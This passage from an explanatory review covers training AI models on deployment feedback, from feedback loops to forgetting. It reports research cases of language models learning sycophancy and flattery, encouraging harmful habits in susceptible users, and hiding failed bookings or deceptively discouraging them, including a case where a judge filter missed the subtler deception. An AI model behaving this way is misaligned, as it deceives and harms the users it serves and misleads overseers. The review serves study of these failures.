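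*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* describes a simulation from the YouTube work that shows how much the correction can matter. Each of ten items, numbered 1 to 10, earns a reward equal to its number. The old policy favours low-reward items, showing item 1 ten times as often as item 10. Without correction, the new policy learns to choose each item in proportion to its reward multiplied by its frequency in the log. This favours the middle items and earns an average of 5.5, the same as choosing at random. With correction, the new policy learns to choose item 10.

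YouTube shows several videos at once, so Chen and colleagues also developed a version of the correction that keeps the model from putting all its probability on the single best video. They report that this version significantly improved recommendations in live experiments. Their results support correcting for one choice at a time, but they don't show that the correction works for the hundreds of dependent choices in a coding task. Cursor avoids most of this problem by training Composer only on user reactions to the model's latest version.

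### People and reactions that the log leaves out

Even with perfect propensities, a log covers only the people who used the product and reacted to it. *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (Morandi and Viswanathan, 2026) studies thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which dissatisfied users are more likely to give. Suppose an assistant satisfies 80 percent of its users, 1 percent of satisfied users leave a thumbs-up, and 10 percent of dissatisfied users leave a thumbs-down. Then 0.8 percent of conversations get a positive rating and 2 percent get a negative one, so only 29 percent of the ratings are positive.

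Collecting more ratings won't help, because the log would look the same if the assistant satisfied only 29 percent of users and everyone was equally likely to leave a rating. Developers need outside information about who responds to tell which explanation is right. In Morandi and Viswanathan's simulations, the plain average of ratings was wrong by 25 to 43 percentage points. A statistical model with rough prior knowledge of response rates reduced the error to between 4 and 13 points, but without that knowledge its error was still 22 to 33 points. They suggest that operators can learn the response rates from their own feedback channels. However, the numbers of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings also depend on quality, so a survey of randomly chosen users would be safer.

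When users leave, their absence biases the log in the other direction. Suppose an assistant writes long answers for 1,000 equally active users. 600 of them like long answers and accept 70 percent, while the other 400 dislike them and accept 30 percent, so the overall acceptance rate is 54 percent. If half of the second group stop using the product, the rate rises to 60 percent although the answers are the same. The share of users who dislike long answers also falls from 40 to 25 percent in the data used to train the next model.

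The logs used for training exclude customers who opt out. These probably include many banks, hospitals and other organisations with confidential code, whose needs may differ from those of hobbyists. Weighting the logged data can't correct for their absence, because they have no chance of appearing in it.

Heavy users count for more in deployment logs. If 10 programmers make 500 requests a day each and 90 make 50, the first 10 supply more than half of the data. Developers can give every user the same total weight, but the company must decide whether the product should serve its average user or its average request. Some heavy use is not ordinary conversation. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) removed almost 12 percent of the WildChat conversations from their analysis in *The Lock-in Hypothesis* because the messages followed repeated templates. Most apparently came from people using the free chat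 site to run their own applications.

An answer's position also affects how people react to it. Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017), in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, assume that attention to the *n*th item in a list falls as $n^{-0.8}$, which roughly matches observed clicks. An item in tenth place then gets about 16 percent of the attention it would get in first. If an agent lists three possible fixes and programmers usually take the first, a model trained on their choices will learn to repeat the old model's ranking. Occasionally shuffling the order would show how much of the preference is due to position.

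### Recommenders that train on their own effects

A model trained on a biased log makes some mistakes. If that model then produces the next training log, the mistakes can grow through a feedback loop. The EU's AI Act will require developers to reduce this risk in high-risk systems that keep learning after deployment.

Chaney and colleagues simulated the loop with 100 users, whose tastes never changed, and ten new items at every step. They trained the recommender either once, after 50 steps, or first after ten steps and then again at each of the remaining 90. They measured how much similar users' choices overlapped and compared this with the overlap under ideal recommendations based on everyone's true tastes.

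After a single round of training, the overlap between similar users' choices rose slightly above the ideal level and then returned to it. With repeated training, the excess overlap kept growing under every method except random recommendation, and users got no more value from what they chose. The users who got the least value tended to be those whose choices had become most like their neighbours'. Ordinary testing can miss this because evaluating on a log collected under one recommender favours similar recommenders.

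*Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues, 2019) also lets users' interests change. In its simulation, a recommender showed 5 of 100 items at a time. Roughly, a click strengthened the user's interest in an item and a missing click weakened it, although some items worked the other way round. All five recommenders tested eventually drove interests to extremes. The recommenders that knew users' interests, or how those interests would change, did this fastest, and random recommendation was slowest. So a more accurate model can make the problem worse.

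A little random exploration sped up the drift, because it helped an otherwise accurate recommender find the items that users could become most attached to. More exploration slowed the drift. For some recommenders, continually adding new items stopped it, because no single item could then keep reappearing.

The researchers' model of users guaranteed that interests would become extreme, so the comparison between recommenders is more informative than the drift itself. Qiu and colleagues note that studies of echo chambers in real recommender systems conflict and that systematic reviews haven't resolved the disagreement.

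### When does retraining settle down?

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, provide a general theory of predictions that affect what they predict. For example, a bank that expects a customer to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. They write $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$ for the distribution of data that results from releasing a model with parameters θ. Each retraining finds the parameters with the smallest loss ℓ on the data that the previous version produced:

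$$\theta_{t+1} = \arg\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{Z \sim \mathcal{D}(\theta_t)}\, \ell(Z; \theta).$$

Suppose the only thing an assistant learns is how long its answers should be, and θ is their length in pages. People who have never used it want one page. They also get used to its habits, and each page it normally writes adds half a page to the length they want. Retraining on their reactions gives

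$$\theta_{t+1} = 1 + 0.5\,\theta_t.$$

If the length starts at 0 pages, repeated retraining moves it to 1, then 1.5, then 1.75, and it approaches 2. At 2 pages, the data match the model, so retraining changes nothing. Perdomo and colleagues call such a model performatively stable.

The coefficient, *k*, determines whether retraining can reach a stable length. If *k* is between 0 and 1, the length approaches 1/(1 − *k*) pages, so a coefficient of 0.9 leads to 10 pages. If *k* is 1, no stable point exists, and answers get a page longer with each retraining. Above 1, they grow by more each time. If *k* is −1, because users react against what they have been getting, the length alternates between 0 and 1 pages.

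Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a single stable point when

$$\varepsilon\,\frac{\beta}{\gamma} < 1.$$

In this notation, ε measures how much the data shift when the parameters change, β limits how sharply the slope of the loss can change, and γ is the minimum amount by which the loss curves upwards. This β is unrelated to the old policy. For squared error in the answer-length example, β equals γ and ε is 0.5, so the left side is 0.5, the same as the coefficient.

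The theorem requires a bowl-shaped loss function with a single lowest point. A neural network's loss doesn't have this shape, and *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey, states that convergence isn't guaranteed if any of the theorem's assumptions fails. A language model retrained on its users' reactions may still converge, but its developers can't use the theorem to predict whether it will.

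A model can settle down without having learned what people want. The assistant's two-page answers fit the data perfectly, but they are twice as long as people wanted before they used it. Someone could reply that users' tastes have really changed and the assistant is right to follow them. The log can't resolve that disagreement because it contains only users' current tastes.

A model may reduce its error by changing the outcomes it predicts. In one of Perdomo and colleagues' examples, the bias of a coin depends partly on the forecast. With suitable numbers, if the forecast is 75 percent heads, the coin lands heads exactly 75 percent of the time. If the forecast is 83 percent, the coin lands heads only 77 percent of the time, but the average error is lower because a more biased coin is easier to predict. Similarly, a system that learns to predict its users could reduce its error by making them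 more predictable.

### Evidence from language models

Qiu and colleagues propose a feedback loop for beliefs, which they call the lock-in hypothesis. In this loop, a chatbot learns a belief from its users and repeats it to them, and the users take the repetition as independent support. The chatbot then learns from their increased confidence. Each cycle counts the same evidence again, so a whole population can become sure of something false.

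In their mathematical model, each user keeps receiving noisy but honest evidence about some quantity. If there are *N* − 1 users, the group is certain to miss the truth when

$$(N-1)\,\lambda_1\lambda_2 > 1,$$

where λ₁ is the weight the chatbot gives to each user's belief and λ₂ the weight each user gives to the chatbot's. A weight of 1 means treating the other's belief as equally reliable to one's own. With 100 users, weights just above 0.1 are enough.

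If λ₁ stays the same as the number of users grows, a chatbot with millions of users should easily meet the condition. If the chatbot instead averages its users' beliefs, λ₁ is 1/(*N* − 1) and the condition becomes λ₂ > 1, which means users would have to trust the chatbot more than themselves. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that people tend to give each opinion less weight in a larger group.

They also ran simulations in which 100 copies of a small language model repeatedly consulted an authority that had read all their opinions. On each of four controversial topics, the group moved close to one extreme. The simulations involved no training, so they show how one language model behaves under such instructions, not what happens when developers retrain a chatbot on its users' conversations.

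Their evidence from real users comes from WildChat, where they measured the diversity of ideas in users' messages about morality, politics and religion. They looked for a sudden change in the trend when the site switched to a new version of GPT, and diversity turned downwards at all three switches they could study. Their other results were less consistent. When they followed the most active users individually, all six measures suggested a loss of diversity, but only two were statistically significant. Over the whole period, diversity in these messages fell among GPT-4 users and rose among GPT-3.5 users.

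Qiu and colleagues describe this as early evidence and say they don't know why the drops occurred. A new version of GPT differs from the old one in ability and style, either of which could change what people ask. OpenAI may not have trained on these conversations, so the study assumes that they resemble the ones OpenAI did train on.

Training on model-written text can reduce variety even if no user changes their mind. Suppose a model uses a technique in 1 percent of its programs, and its successor learns only from 100 programs that the model wrote. There is a 37 percent chance that none of the 100 contains the technique, in which case the successor has no way to learn it. Researchers call the resulting loss of quality over many generations model collapse.

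In deployment logs, users filter the model's answers, which should remove many mistakes but can also magnify a slight preference. Suppose a model produces two kinds of answer equally often, and users accept 52 percent of one and 50 percent of the other. If each new version imitates the accepted answers, the odds in favour of the first kind rise by 4 percent a round. After 100 rounds, which would take about three weeks at one release every five hours, the first kind makes up 98 percent of the output. This happens whether users prefer it because it is clearer or because it flatters them.

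### What the statistical remedies can fix

Randomised exploration directly records the outcomes of actions the agent would otherwise not take, and it can do so with little loss in performance. If the agent in the first example used B on all but a random tenth of its tasks, acceptance would fall only from 60 to 59 percent. For long tasks, developers can randomise a single choice, such as whether to write a test first, and leave the rest of the policy unchanged. All the other ratios then equal 1, so the weight stays small however long the task is.

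Microsoft's Decision Service could experiment on MSN's readers because editors had already approved every article. Exploration is much harder to justify when an action could delete a customer's database. So deployment logs will contain few dangerous actions, and developers will need simulations to learn about them.

A learned reward model can fill some gaps in the logs, but training then favours options whose rewards the model overestimates. If 100 untested options are equally good and the predictions have a standard error of 5 points, the highest-rated option will look about 12.5 points better than it is. *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026) describes a system that periodically tests highly rated proposals from the current policy and adds the real results to the reward model's records. This uses exploration efficiently because it tests the predictions that training is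 about to rely on.

Propensities are easy to record while the system is generating a response, because a language model already computes the probability of each token. However, the harness may retry a failed call, filter an answer or send the request to another model, so developers have to record these steps too. In a preliminary test, Chaney and colleagues found that weighting the data could both increase the value users got and make their choices less alike.

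Developers need a control group to tell whether the product has changed its users, because propensities don't show this. Suppose the assistant always gives one-page answers to one randomly chosen group of users and two-page answers to another. In the earlier example, the first group will come to want 1.5 pages and the second 2. Developers can calculate the coefficient of 0.5 from this difference, which they couldn't do if everyone had used the same version. But the groups must stay separate for as long as a habit takes to form, so a two-week A/B test would probably be too short, and one group may miss real improvements for months.

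Older data can also help, although they are off-policy. *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami, 2024) proves that training on data from several earlier rounds reaches a stable point in a wider range of problems. If users react against what they have been getting, so that *k* is −1, averaging the last two rounds makes the answer length settle at half a page instead of alternating. Averaging doesn't help when *k* is 1, because there is no stable point.

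Fresh data from people outside the loop can create one. Suppose a share *m* of each training set comes from people who have never used the assistant and want one page. The update becomes

$$\theta_{t+1} = 1 + (1 - m)\,k\,\theta_t.$$

When *k* is 1, a fifth of outside data is enough to stop the answers from growing endlessly, but they still settle at five pages. When half the data is from outside, they settle at two pages. Outside data therefore limits the drift but doesn't remove it, and such data will become harder to find as more people use the same few assistants.

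## What happens when a model is trained to win users' approval?

The assistant in the answer-length example drifted because it fitted data it had helped to shape. Reinforcement learning pushes a model harder, because it favours any behaviour that raises the reward. If the reward is users' approval, one such behaviour is sycophancy, flattering people or agreeing with them more than they deserve. The best-documented case in a live product is an update to ChatGPT that OpenAI released in April 2025 and withdrew within days.

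### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company updates models such as GPT-4o, which was ChatGPT's default at the time. Engineers often test many small changes to the training process separately, then combine them in one updated model. During reinforcement learning, they score each answer on several reward signals, such as whether it is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The relative weights of these signals shape how the model behaves.

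The April update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT's users, along with memory changes and fresher data. In its early assessment, OpenAI said that each change had looked beneficial by itself, but that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Users' ratings sometimes favour agreeable answers, so the new reward probably amplified the shift toward sycophancy.

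An invented example shows how two harmless changes can combine badly. Suppose the main reward scores a candid answer 0.2 higher than a flattering one, while the thumbs reward scores the flattering one 0.5 higher. If the thumbs reward gets 20 percent of the total weight, the candid answer is still ahead:

$$0.8 \times 0.2 - 0.2 \times 0.5 = +0.06.$$

Now suppose another change halves the main reward's margin for the candid answer, to 0.1. Either change alone would leave the candid answer ahead, but with both its lead becomes 0.8 × 0.1 − 0.2 × 0.5 = −0.02, so training favours flattery.

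OpenAI's offline tests generally looked good, but none of the tests it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. The small group of users who tried the model in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, though they were more concerned about tone and style than about sycophancy. OpenAI decided to trust the users' reactions and now says this was "the wrong call".

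For *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025), Kashmir Hill and Jennifer Valentino-DeVries of the New York Times interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees about this period. They report that the rate at which people returned to ChatGPT each day or week had become an important measure at the company. Four employees said that users in the A/B test preferred the winning version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found HH too eager to validate users and keep them talking, and employees discussed the problem in a dedicated Slack channel. The company gave more weight to the metrics than to these concerns.

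OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday, April 25. Over the weekend, users complained that the model flattered them absurdly. When one of them mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on Sunday night and began restoring the previous version, GG, on Monday. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had described the last couple of updates as too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. OpenAI kept GG to preserve its gains in maths, science and coding.

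The company then changed its release rules. It now says it will block a release over problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality, even if the evidence is a tester's impression and the A/B test looks good. It also promised to test for sycophancy before each release and, in some cases, to run an early trial with volunteers.

### Do people prefer an assistant that takes their side?

People outside OpenAI's A/B tests have also liked agreeable models. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments on advice about personal conflicts. In the first, 804 people imagined themselves in a dispute and read an AI's verdict on it. In the second, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with a version of GPT-4o over eight rounds. The researchers randomly assigned each person an AI that took their side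 or one that told them they were wrong. The table shows how average ratings from people with the supportive AI differed from those of the other group.

| Rating | Imagined conflict | Own conflict |
|---|---|---|
| I was in the right | +62% | +25% |
| I would apologise or try to repair things | −28% | −10% |
| Quality of the AI's answers | +9% | +9% |
| Trust in the AI's competence | +6% | +8% |
| I would use it again for similar questions | +13% | +13% |

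A company that trained on any of the last three ratings would reward the AI that made people less willing to apologise. Participants described the two AIs as objective or unbiased about equally often, so many may not have recognised the support as flattery.

The comparison in the second experiment is somewhat artificial because the other AI was instructed to treat the participant's actions as unreasonable and morally unacceptable. The results therefore show that people prefer an AI that defends them to one that condemns them, but they might have preferred a balanced adviser to either. Participants also reported only what they intended to do.

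Sycophancy was common before ChatGPT's April update, so approval ratings from that update can't be the only source of it. Cheng and colleagues tested 11 models, including a version of GPT-4o from November 2024, on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had judged all of these posters to be in the wrong, but the models sided with the poster 51 percent of the time on average.

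### Hearts and goodbyes at Meta

OpenAI hasn't published the weights it used, so outsiders can't tell how much weight on approval was too much. Han and colleagues at Meta varied this weight across three versions of a Llama 3 model with 70 billion parameters. They kept the weights on helpfulness (0.7) and safety (0.3) fixed and changed only the weight on a prediction of whether users would leave a heart. They then tested each version on at least a million prompts from live users.

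| Weight on hearts | Hearts from live users | Helpfulness score | Safety violations in offline tests | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Baseline | 1.53 | 11.4% | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 1.46 | 12.8% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 1.28 | 12.7% | 2.8% |

Hearts are rare, so a 28 percent increase raises them from 1,000 to about 1,280 per million messages. The smaller increase is uncertain, with a 95 percent confidence interval from just under 1 percent to about 19 percent.

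Han and colleagues describe the change in helpfulness as a fall of 16 percent for the version with the highest weight. That percentage is hard to interpret because only differences between these scores have a clear meaning. Under the formula Meta used to compare advertisements for AdLlama, the gap of 0.25 would mean that people preferred the baseline's answer about 56 percent of the time. Helpfulness therefore fell modestly for any one answer, although the paper's introduction says that the training maintained it.

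The goodbyes came from a correlation in the training data. People often leave a heart as they finish a pleasant chat, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to receive one. The reward model learned this pattern, and the chatbot then learned to say goodbye. The version with the highest weight sometimes said goodbye turn after turn, especially when the user's message was unclear. A heart-trained model also answered a greeting with a farewell. Both heart-trained versions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

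Apart from the farewells, training mainly made the tone more cheerful. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. The reward model was poor at distinguishing true answers from false ones, so a warm but false answer could score well.

### Rewarding longer conversations

Chai Research runs an app where people talk to chatbots playing friends, mentors or fictional characters. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) trained a reward model to predict whether the user would keep talking after a given reply. For each message, a chatbot with 6 billion parameters wrote four candidate replies, and the app showed the one the reward model scored highest. This method selected among replies without changing the chatbot's weights, so it wasn't reinforcement learning, though the researchers planned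 to use the same data to retrain the chatbot later.

Selection increased the average length of conversations by up to 70 percent. In a separate test lasting 30 days, Chai compared three reward models with the unassisted chatbot:

| The reward model predicted that the user would | Conversation length | Users returning on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Keep talking | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| Not ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
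| Do both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The day-30 figures are uncertain by about 4.5 points either way. The first reward lengthened conversations most but did least to bring people back, so two measures of engagement can rank the same rewards differently. Explicit ratings were less useful. A reward model that predicted four-star ratings, the highest available, had no clear effect on conversation length, perhaps because 84 percent of rated messages already had four stars.

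Irvine and colleagues treated engagement as the purpose of a social chatbot and didn't measure whether users were better off. Engagement may be a reasonable goal for an entertainment app. It is riskier when a lonely or distressed person treats the chatbot as a friend, because the replies that keep them talking may not help them.

### An experiment with users who reward bad advice

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested what this kind of training could lead to if some users rewarded harmful behaviour. Testing this on real people would have been unethical, so they used language models to play the users. They created four settings with about 128,000 opening situations.

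| Setting | What the simulated user rewards | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style chat | Support for a habit such as gambling, drug use or violence | To encourage the habit |
| Booking a flight, hotel, table or event | A successful booking, although the booking tool always fails | To claim success, hide the error or discourage the booking |
| Advice on trying something risky | Conversations in which they go ahead and enjoy it | To leave out the risks |
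| Political questions | Agreement | To agree with even extreme views |

The model was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which had already been through safety training. In each round, it talked to the simulated users, who rated its messages from 1 to 10. The researchers used the average rating implied by the simulator's probabilities,

$$R = \sum_{k=1}^{10} k\,P(k),$$

to rank the conversations. They treated the top sixteenth as if users had given a thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth as if they had given a thumbs-down. Then they updated the model by Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO), a method that learns from separate good and bad examples and so doesn't need two answers to the same request. The updated model began the next round.

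Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training and became more extreme. In one conversation, a pharmacist with a gambling problem considered selling medication from work to buy lottery tickets, and the trained model called the plan clever. Training had a similar effect on three Gemma 2 models, the largest with 27 billion parameters.

In the first experiments, every user rewarded bad behaviour. Williams and colleagues then made most of the therapy users reward good advice, leaving only 2 percent who rewarded encouragement. The model still learned to encourage those few while giving the others appropriate advice. This makes sense if we split the average reward by type of user:

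$$\mathbb{E}[R] = 0.02\;\mathbb{E}[R \mid \text{susceptible}] + 0.98\;\mathbb{E}[R \mid \text{other}].$$

If the model can tell the groups apart, it can increase the first term without reducing the second. If a group is small, the model may learn more slowly, but the same behaviour still earns the most approval.

In the main version of this test, the model could read a profile that described the susceptible users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot. Other versions gave less obvious clues. When the only difference was that susceptible users liked red and the others liked blue, the model learned to use the colour to tell them apart. When the opening messages were identical, it had to work out the difference during the conversation. In that version, it behaved harmfully in 75 percent of conversations with susceptible users and 20 percent of those with the others.

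When a model has only imperfect clues about which users are susceptible, whether it gains reward by encouraging them depends partly on how common they are. Suppose some turn of phrase appears in 90 percent of susceptible users' messages and 1 percent of other people's. If 2 percent of users are susceptible, someone who uses the phrase has a 65 percent chance of being one of them. If encouragement gains as much reward with a susceptible user as it loses with anyone else, it raises the average reward whenever that chance is above half. If only 0.07 percent of users were susceptible, the chance would be 6 percent and encouragement would lower the average reward. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 0.07 percent of ChatGPT users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania in a sample that OpenAI analysed after August 2025. That share of all ChatGPT users is about 560,000 people. Someone in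 a crisis may give much stronger clues than a turn of phrase, so encouraging them could still raise the average reward even if the group is small.

### Why the safeguards only partly worked

Williams and colleagues first tried mixing standard safety data into every round of training. In the therapy setting, this did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when safety data made up as much as three quarters of the training data. The safety data did improve the model's scores on public tests of sycophancy and toxicity, so a developer who relied on those tests could have concluded the problem was solved.

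The tests were weak evidence because many of the harmful models scored about the same as the original. When only 2 percent of users were susceptible, the difference disappeared. A general test contains few of the situations in which such a model misbehaves. OpenAI had a similar difficulty with GPT-4o, although in that case the flattery affected ordinary conversations and OpenAI's tests didn't measure it.

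The second safeguard was a judge, GPT-4o-mini, which removed harmful conversations before the model was trained on them. The researchers tried giving the judge a general instruction, a written list of principles, and a five-point scale of harm. They also tried keeping the rejected conversations as negative examples, much as Cursor did with Composer's broken tool calls. Filtering often reduced the harm, but no version was clearly best.

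The filtering failed in different ways depending on the setting. In the therapy and political conversations, the judge removed most of the openly harmful examples, but the model could still learn harmful behaviour from the borderline ones that remained. In the booking setting, the judge recognised false claims that a booking had succeeded but often missed subtler deception, even though its instructions stated that users couldn't see the tool's errors and that hiding them was deceptive. The model stopped making those false claims and started discouraging people from booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such bad weather.

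Asking the model to reason in writing before it answered didn't help either. A developer who read this reasoning would sometimes have seen an open intention to deceive, but the model almost always justified the harmful advice as good for the user.

Because the users were simulated, these results are limited evidence about real products. Real booking tools usually work, and most people who ask for help with an addiction don't reward encouragement to continue. The experiment shows what happens when a model is trained on exploitable feedback, but it doesn't measure how much of that feedback a real company collects. It also used small models, and a more capable one might recognise and resist more of these situations or exploit them more skilfully.

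### Are real users harder to fool?

Jackson and colleagues at Cursor accept that live training gives a model more opportunities for reward hacking, but they argue that it is harder to get away with. A model that cheats in a simulation gets a higher score, whereas real users are trying to get something done and are less forgiving, so each attempted hack becomes a bug report. Jackson and colleagues add that if the reward truly captures what users want, increasing it must make the model better. This is correct but not very reassuring, because reward hacking occurs when the reward fails to capture what users want.

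Users can expose a hack only if they notice it, object to it and react in a way that the company records. The cases so far differ on all three conditions.

| Behaviour | Could users see it at the time? | Did they object? | How people found it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Composer asks questions to avoid risky edits | Yes | Cursor doesn't report whether they did | Cursor saw the editing rate fall |
| Meta's assistant keeps saying goodbye | Yes | Not enough to reduce hearts overall | Researchers read and counted replies |
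| GPT-4o flatters users | Often | Some did, but A/B testers preferred it | Testers' doubts, then public complaints |
| A model invents a booking (simulated) | No | Not before giving feedback | Researchers knew the tool had failed |
| A model encourages a harmful habit (simulated) | Yes | No, they welcomed it | A separate model judged the conversations |

GPT-4o is the best evidence for Cursor's view, since within two days users identified a problem that OpenAI's formal tests had missed. But they reported it in public posts, and the ratings used as a reward had probably helped cause it. Composer's excessive questions are weaker evidence, because the model would have seemed to be improving if Cursor's engineers had looked only at the reward.

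The time limit on feedback matters too. Composer usually hears from the programmer within an hour, which is long enough to discover that code doesn't run but often too short to discover a security flaw. Suppose a travel assistant earns −1 when it admits that a booking failed, because the customer is annoyed. If it falsely claims success it earns +1, or −5 if the customer discovers the truth before the company calculates the reward. When a fraction *q* of customers discover it in time, the average reward for lying is

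$$(1-q) - 5q = 1 - 6q,$$

which is higher than −1 whenever *q* is below one third. Training would therefore favour the lie if only a quarter of customers checked within the hour, even though every customer would be furious at the airport.

Cursor's argument is strongest for its own product, where many failures soon become obvious and programmers have no reason to want them. Personal advice is the weakest case, because the harm may come much later and the person may prefer the bad answer.

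### Longer-term measures and smaller weights

After the GPT-4o rollback, Fortune (2025) reported that experts saw no easy fix for sycophancy and thought a full solution would require substantial changes to training. OpenAI had already announced one such change in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, which says the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and would in future weight long-term satisfaction heavily.

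Waiting longer would help with the false booking, since nearly every customer would eventually discover it. It helps less with flattery. HH did better than its rivals on daily returns, which is already a longer-term measure than a thumbs-up. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, participants who got the supportive AI said they were more likely to use it again. Someone dependent on a chatbot also returns every day. Research by OpenAI and MIT, which included a month-long study of 981 people, found that those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Their difficulties may have led to the heavy use rather than resulted from it, but either way a company can't assume that frequent use means a person is doing well.

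For a better long-term measure, a company could ask users about something other than the assistant, such as by asking a sample of them a month later whether they had settled the conflict they described. Few people would answer, many other things would have affected the outcome, and some users would object to the question. This would be much slower than counting thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, but flattery alone wouldn't improve the result.

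Another remedy, which Han and colleagues found practical, is to limit the weight on approval. This reduced the distortion but didn't remove it. At a weight of 0.1, the model gained some hearts, lost little helpfulness and showed none of the repetitive farewells, but the share of replies containing "bye" still nearly tripled.

The right limit on the thumbs reward's weight also depends on the other rewards, so the same weight can be safe in one update and too high in the next. In the example with two combined changes, the combined reward favours candour as long as the thumbs reward has less than 29 percent of the weight. Once the second change makes the main reward favour candour less, that limit falls to 17 percent.

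Han and colleagues suggest making helpfulness a condition instead of one term in a sum:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}[r_{\text{heart}}] \quad \text{subject to} \quad r_{\text{help}} \ge c.$$

Under this rule, any answer that scores below *c* is unacceptable however much users like it, whereas in a sum, enough hearts can make up for an unhelpful answer. The model could still say goodbye when someone was leaving, but not in reply to a greeting. Han and colleagues haven't tested the idea, and it would work only where the helpfulness model gives bad answers low scores. The judge in the booking experiment shows how easily a model can miss a subtly bad answer.

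Human testers can catch problems that no reward model detects, as they did with HH. They are more likely to notice a change in tone that affects every user than harmful advice given to one user in fifty. To find harmful advice of this kind, Williams and colleagues recommend inspecting suspicious conversations from the training data, because those contain the situations in which the model learned to misbehave.

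Companies also have a commercial reason to give approval more weight. OpenAI's next default model, GPT-5, was less validating, and some users complained that it was colder. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told employees that the safer version wasn't connecting with users. He linked to a memo whose goals included a 5 percent increase in daily users by the end of the year.

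## What stops a deployed model from learning continually?

Even if a company found a reward that a model couldn't raise by flattering users, it would still struggle to train one network on an endless stream of user interactions, because standard training methods work best when a model can repeat a fixed set of tasks.

### New skills that overwrite old ones

A network uses the same weights for many skills, so an update that improves one can damage another. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. If programmers spend a month asking a coding agent to fix web pages, training on that month's data doesn't reward the agent for keeping its ability to repair database queries.

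Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, found that how much a model forgets depends on how it learns. They compared GRPO with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates answers that someone else supplies. They taught a language model with 3 billion parameters to do maths, answer chemistry questions or use tools, then tested it on six unrelated benchmarks. As the new skill improved, the benchmark scores hardly changed with GRPO but fell substantially with supervised fine-tuning, where even a small gain in maths came with a sharp drop. A robot-control model that learned to pick up a can showed the same pattern.

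The best predictor of forgetting was the KL divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities on the new task have moved from the original ones. It explained 71 percent of the variation in forgetting in language models and 96 percent in a toy experiment with handwritten digits. In the toy experiment, the size of the weight changes explained 34 to 58 percent.

An invented example shows why the two kinds of training differ. Suppose a coding agent fixes a certain bug by method A 40 percent of the time and by method B 10 percent of the time, and fails otherwise. Reinforcement learning that rewards success can keep A and B in the same proportion, ending at 80 and 20 percent. Supervised training on examples that all use B ends at 100 percent B. The distance from the original policy $\pi_0$ is

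$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \sum_a \pi(a)\,\ln\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_0(a)},$$

which is 0.69 in the first case and 2.30 in the second. Both agents now always fix the bug, but the second has moved over three times as far. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under idealised conditions, policy-gradient training ends at the successful policy closest to where it started. (Their best predictor swaps π and π₀ in the formula, but this version did nearly as well in the toy experiment.)

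The protection against forgetting comes from training on answers the model already tends to give. When Shenfeld and colleagues trained a model to imitate only its own correct answers, it forgot roughly as little as it did with GRPO. In the toy experiment, supervised training on answers chosen to minimise the KL divergence preserved old skills even better than reinforcement learning did. These results favour training on reactions to the model's latest version, as Cursor does with Composer, over imitating the code that programmers keep, as Tencent's Echo does. Training on the model's own answers also limits what it can learn, because an agent that never guesses the name of a company's private function can't be rewarded for using it.

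Dong and colleagues found something similar in Online Experiential Learning, where a model learns to match a copy of itself that is given a list of lessons. The model followed instructions almost as well as before when it trained on its own answers, but it got steadily worse at this when it imitated the copy's answers.

These experiments used small models and one or two rounds of training. A deployed model might go through thousands of updates, and many small shifts could add up to a large one.

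Developers have two other common defences. One is replay, which mixes old training examples with the new ones and so requires storing the old data and processing it again. The other is to freeze the original weights and train a small adapter alongside them. For a layer with 4,096 by 4,096 weights, a typical adapter of rank 16 has 131,072 numbers to train instead of 16.8 million. Removing the adapter restores the original model exactly, but the adapter can harm old skills while it is in use. Customers with separate adapters also don't benefit from each other's experience.

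### Networks that stop learning

A network can also lose the ability to learn new things, whether or not it remembers the old ones. *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, including Sutton, Nature, 2024) demonstrated this loss in three settings.

In one experiment, an image-recognition network learned thousands of tasks in a row, each to tell apart two kinds of object, such as cats and houses, using 1,200 training images. The tasks didn't get harder, and the network kept its weights between them, except those feeding its output units. On early tasks it classified up to 88 percent of the test images correctly. By the 2,000th task it was at best slightly better than a linear model, which can't learn its own features, and with some learning rates it was worse.

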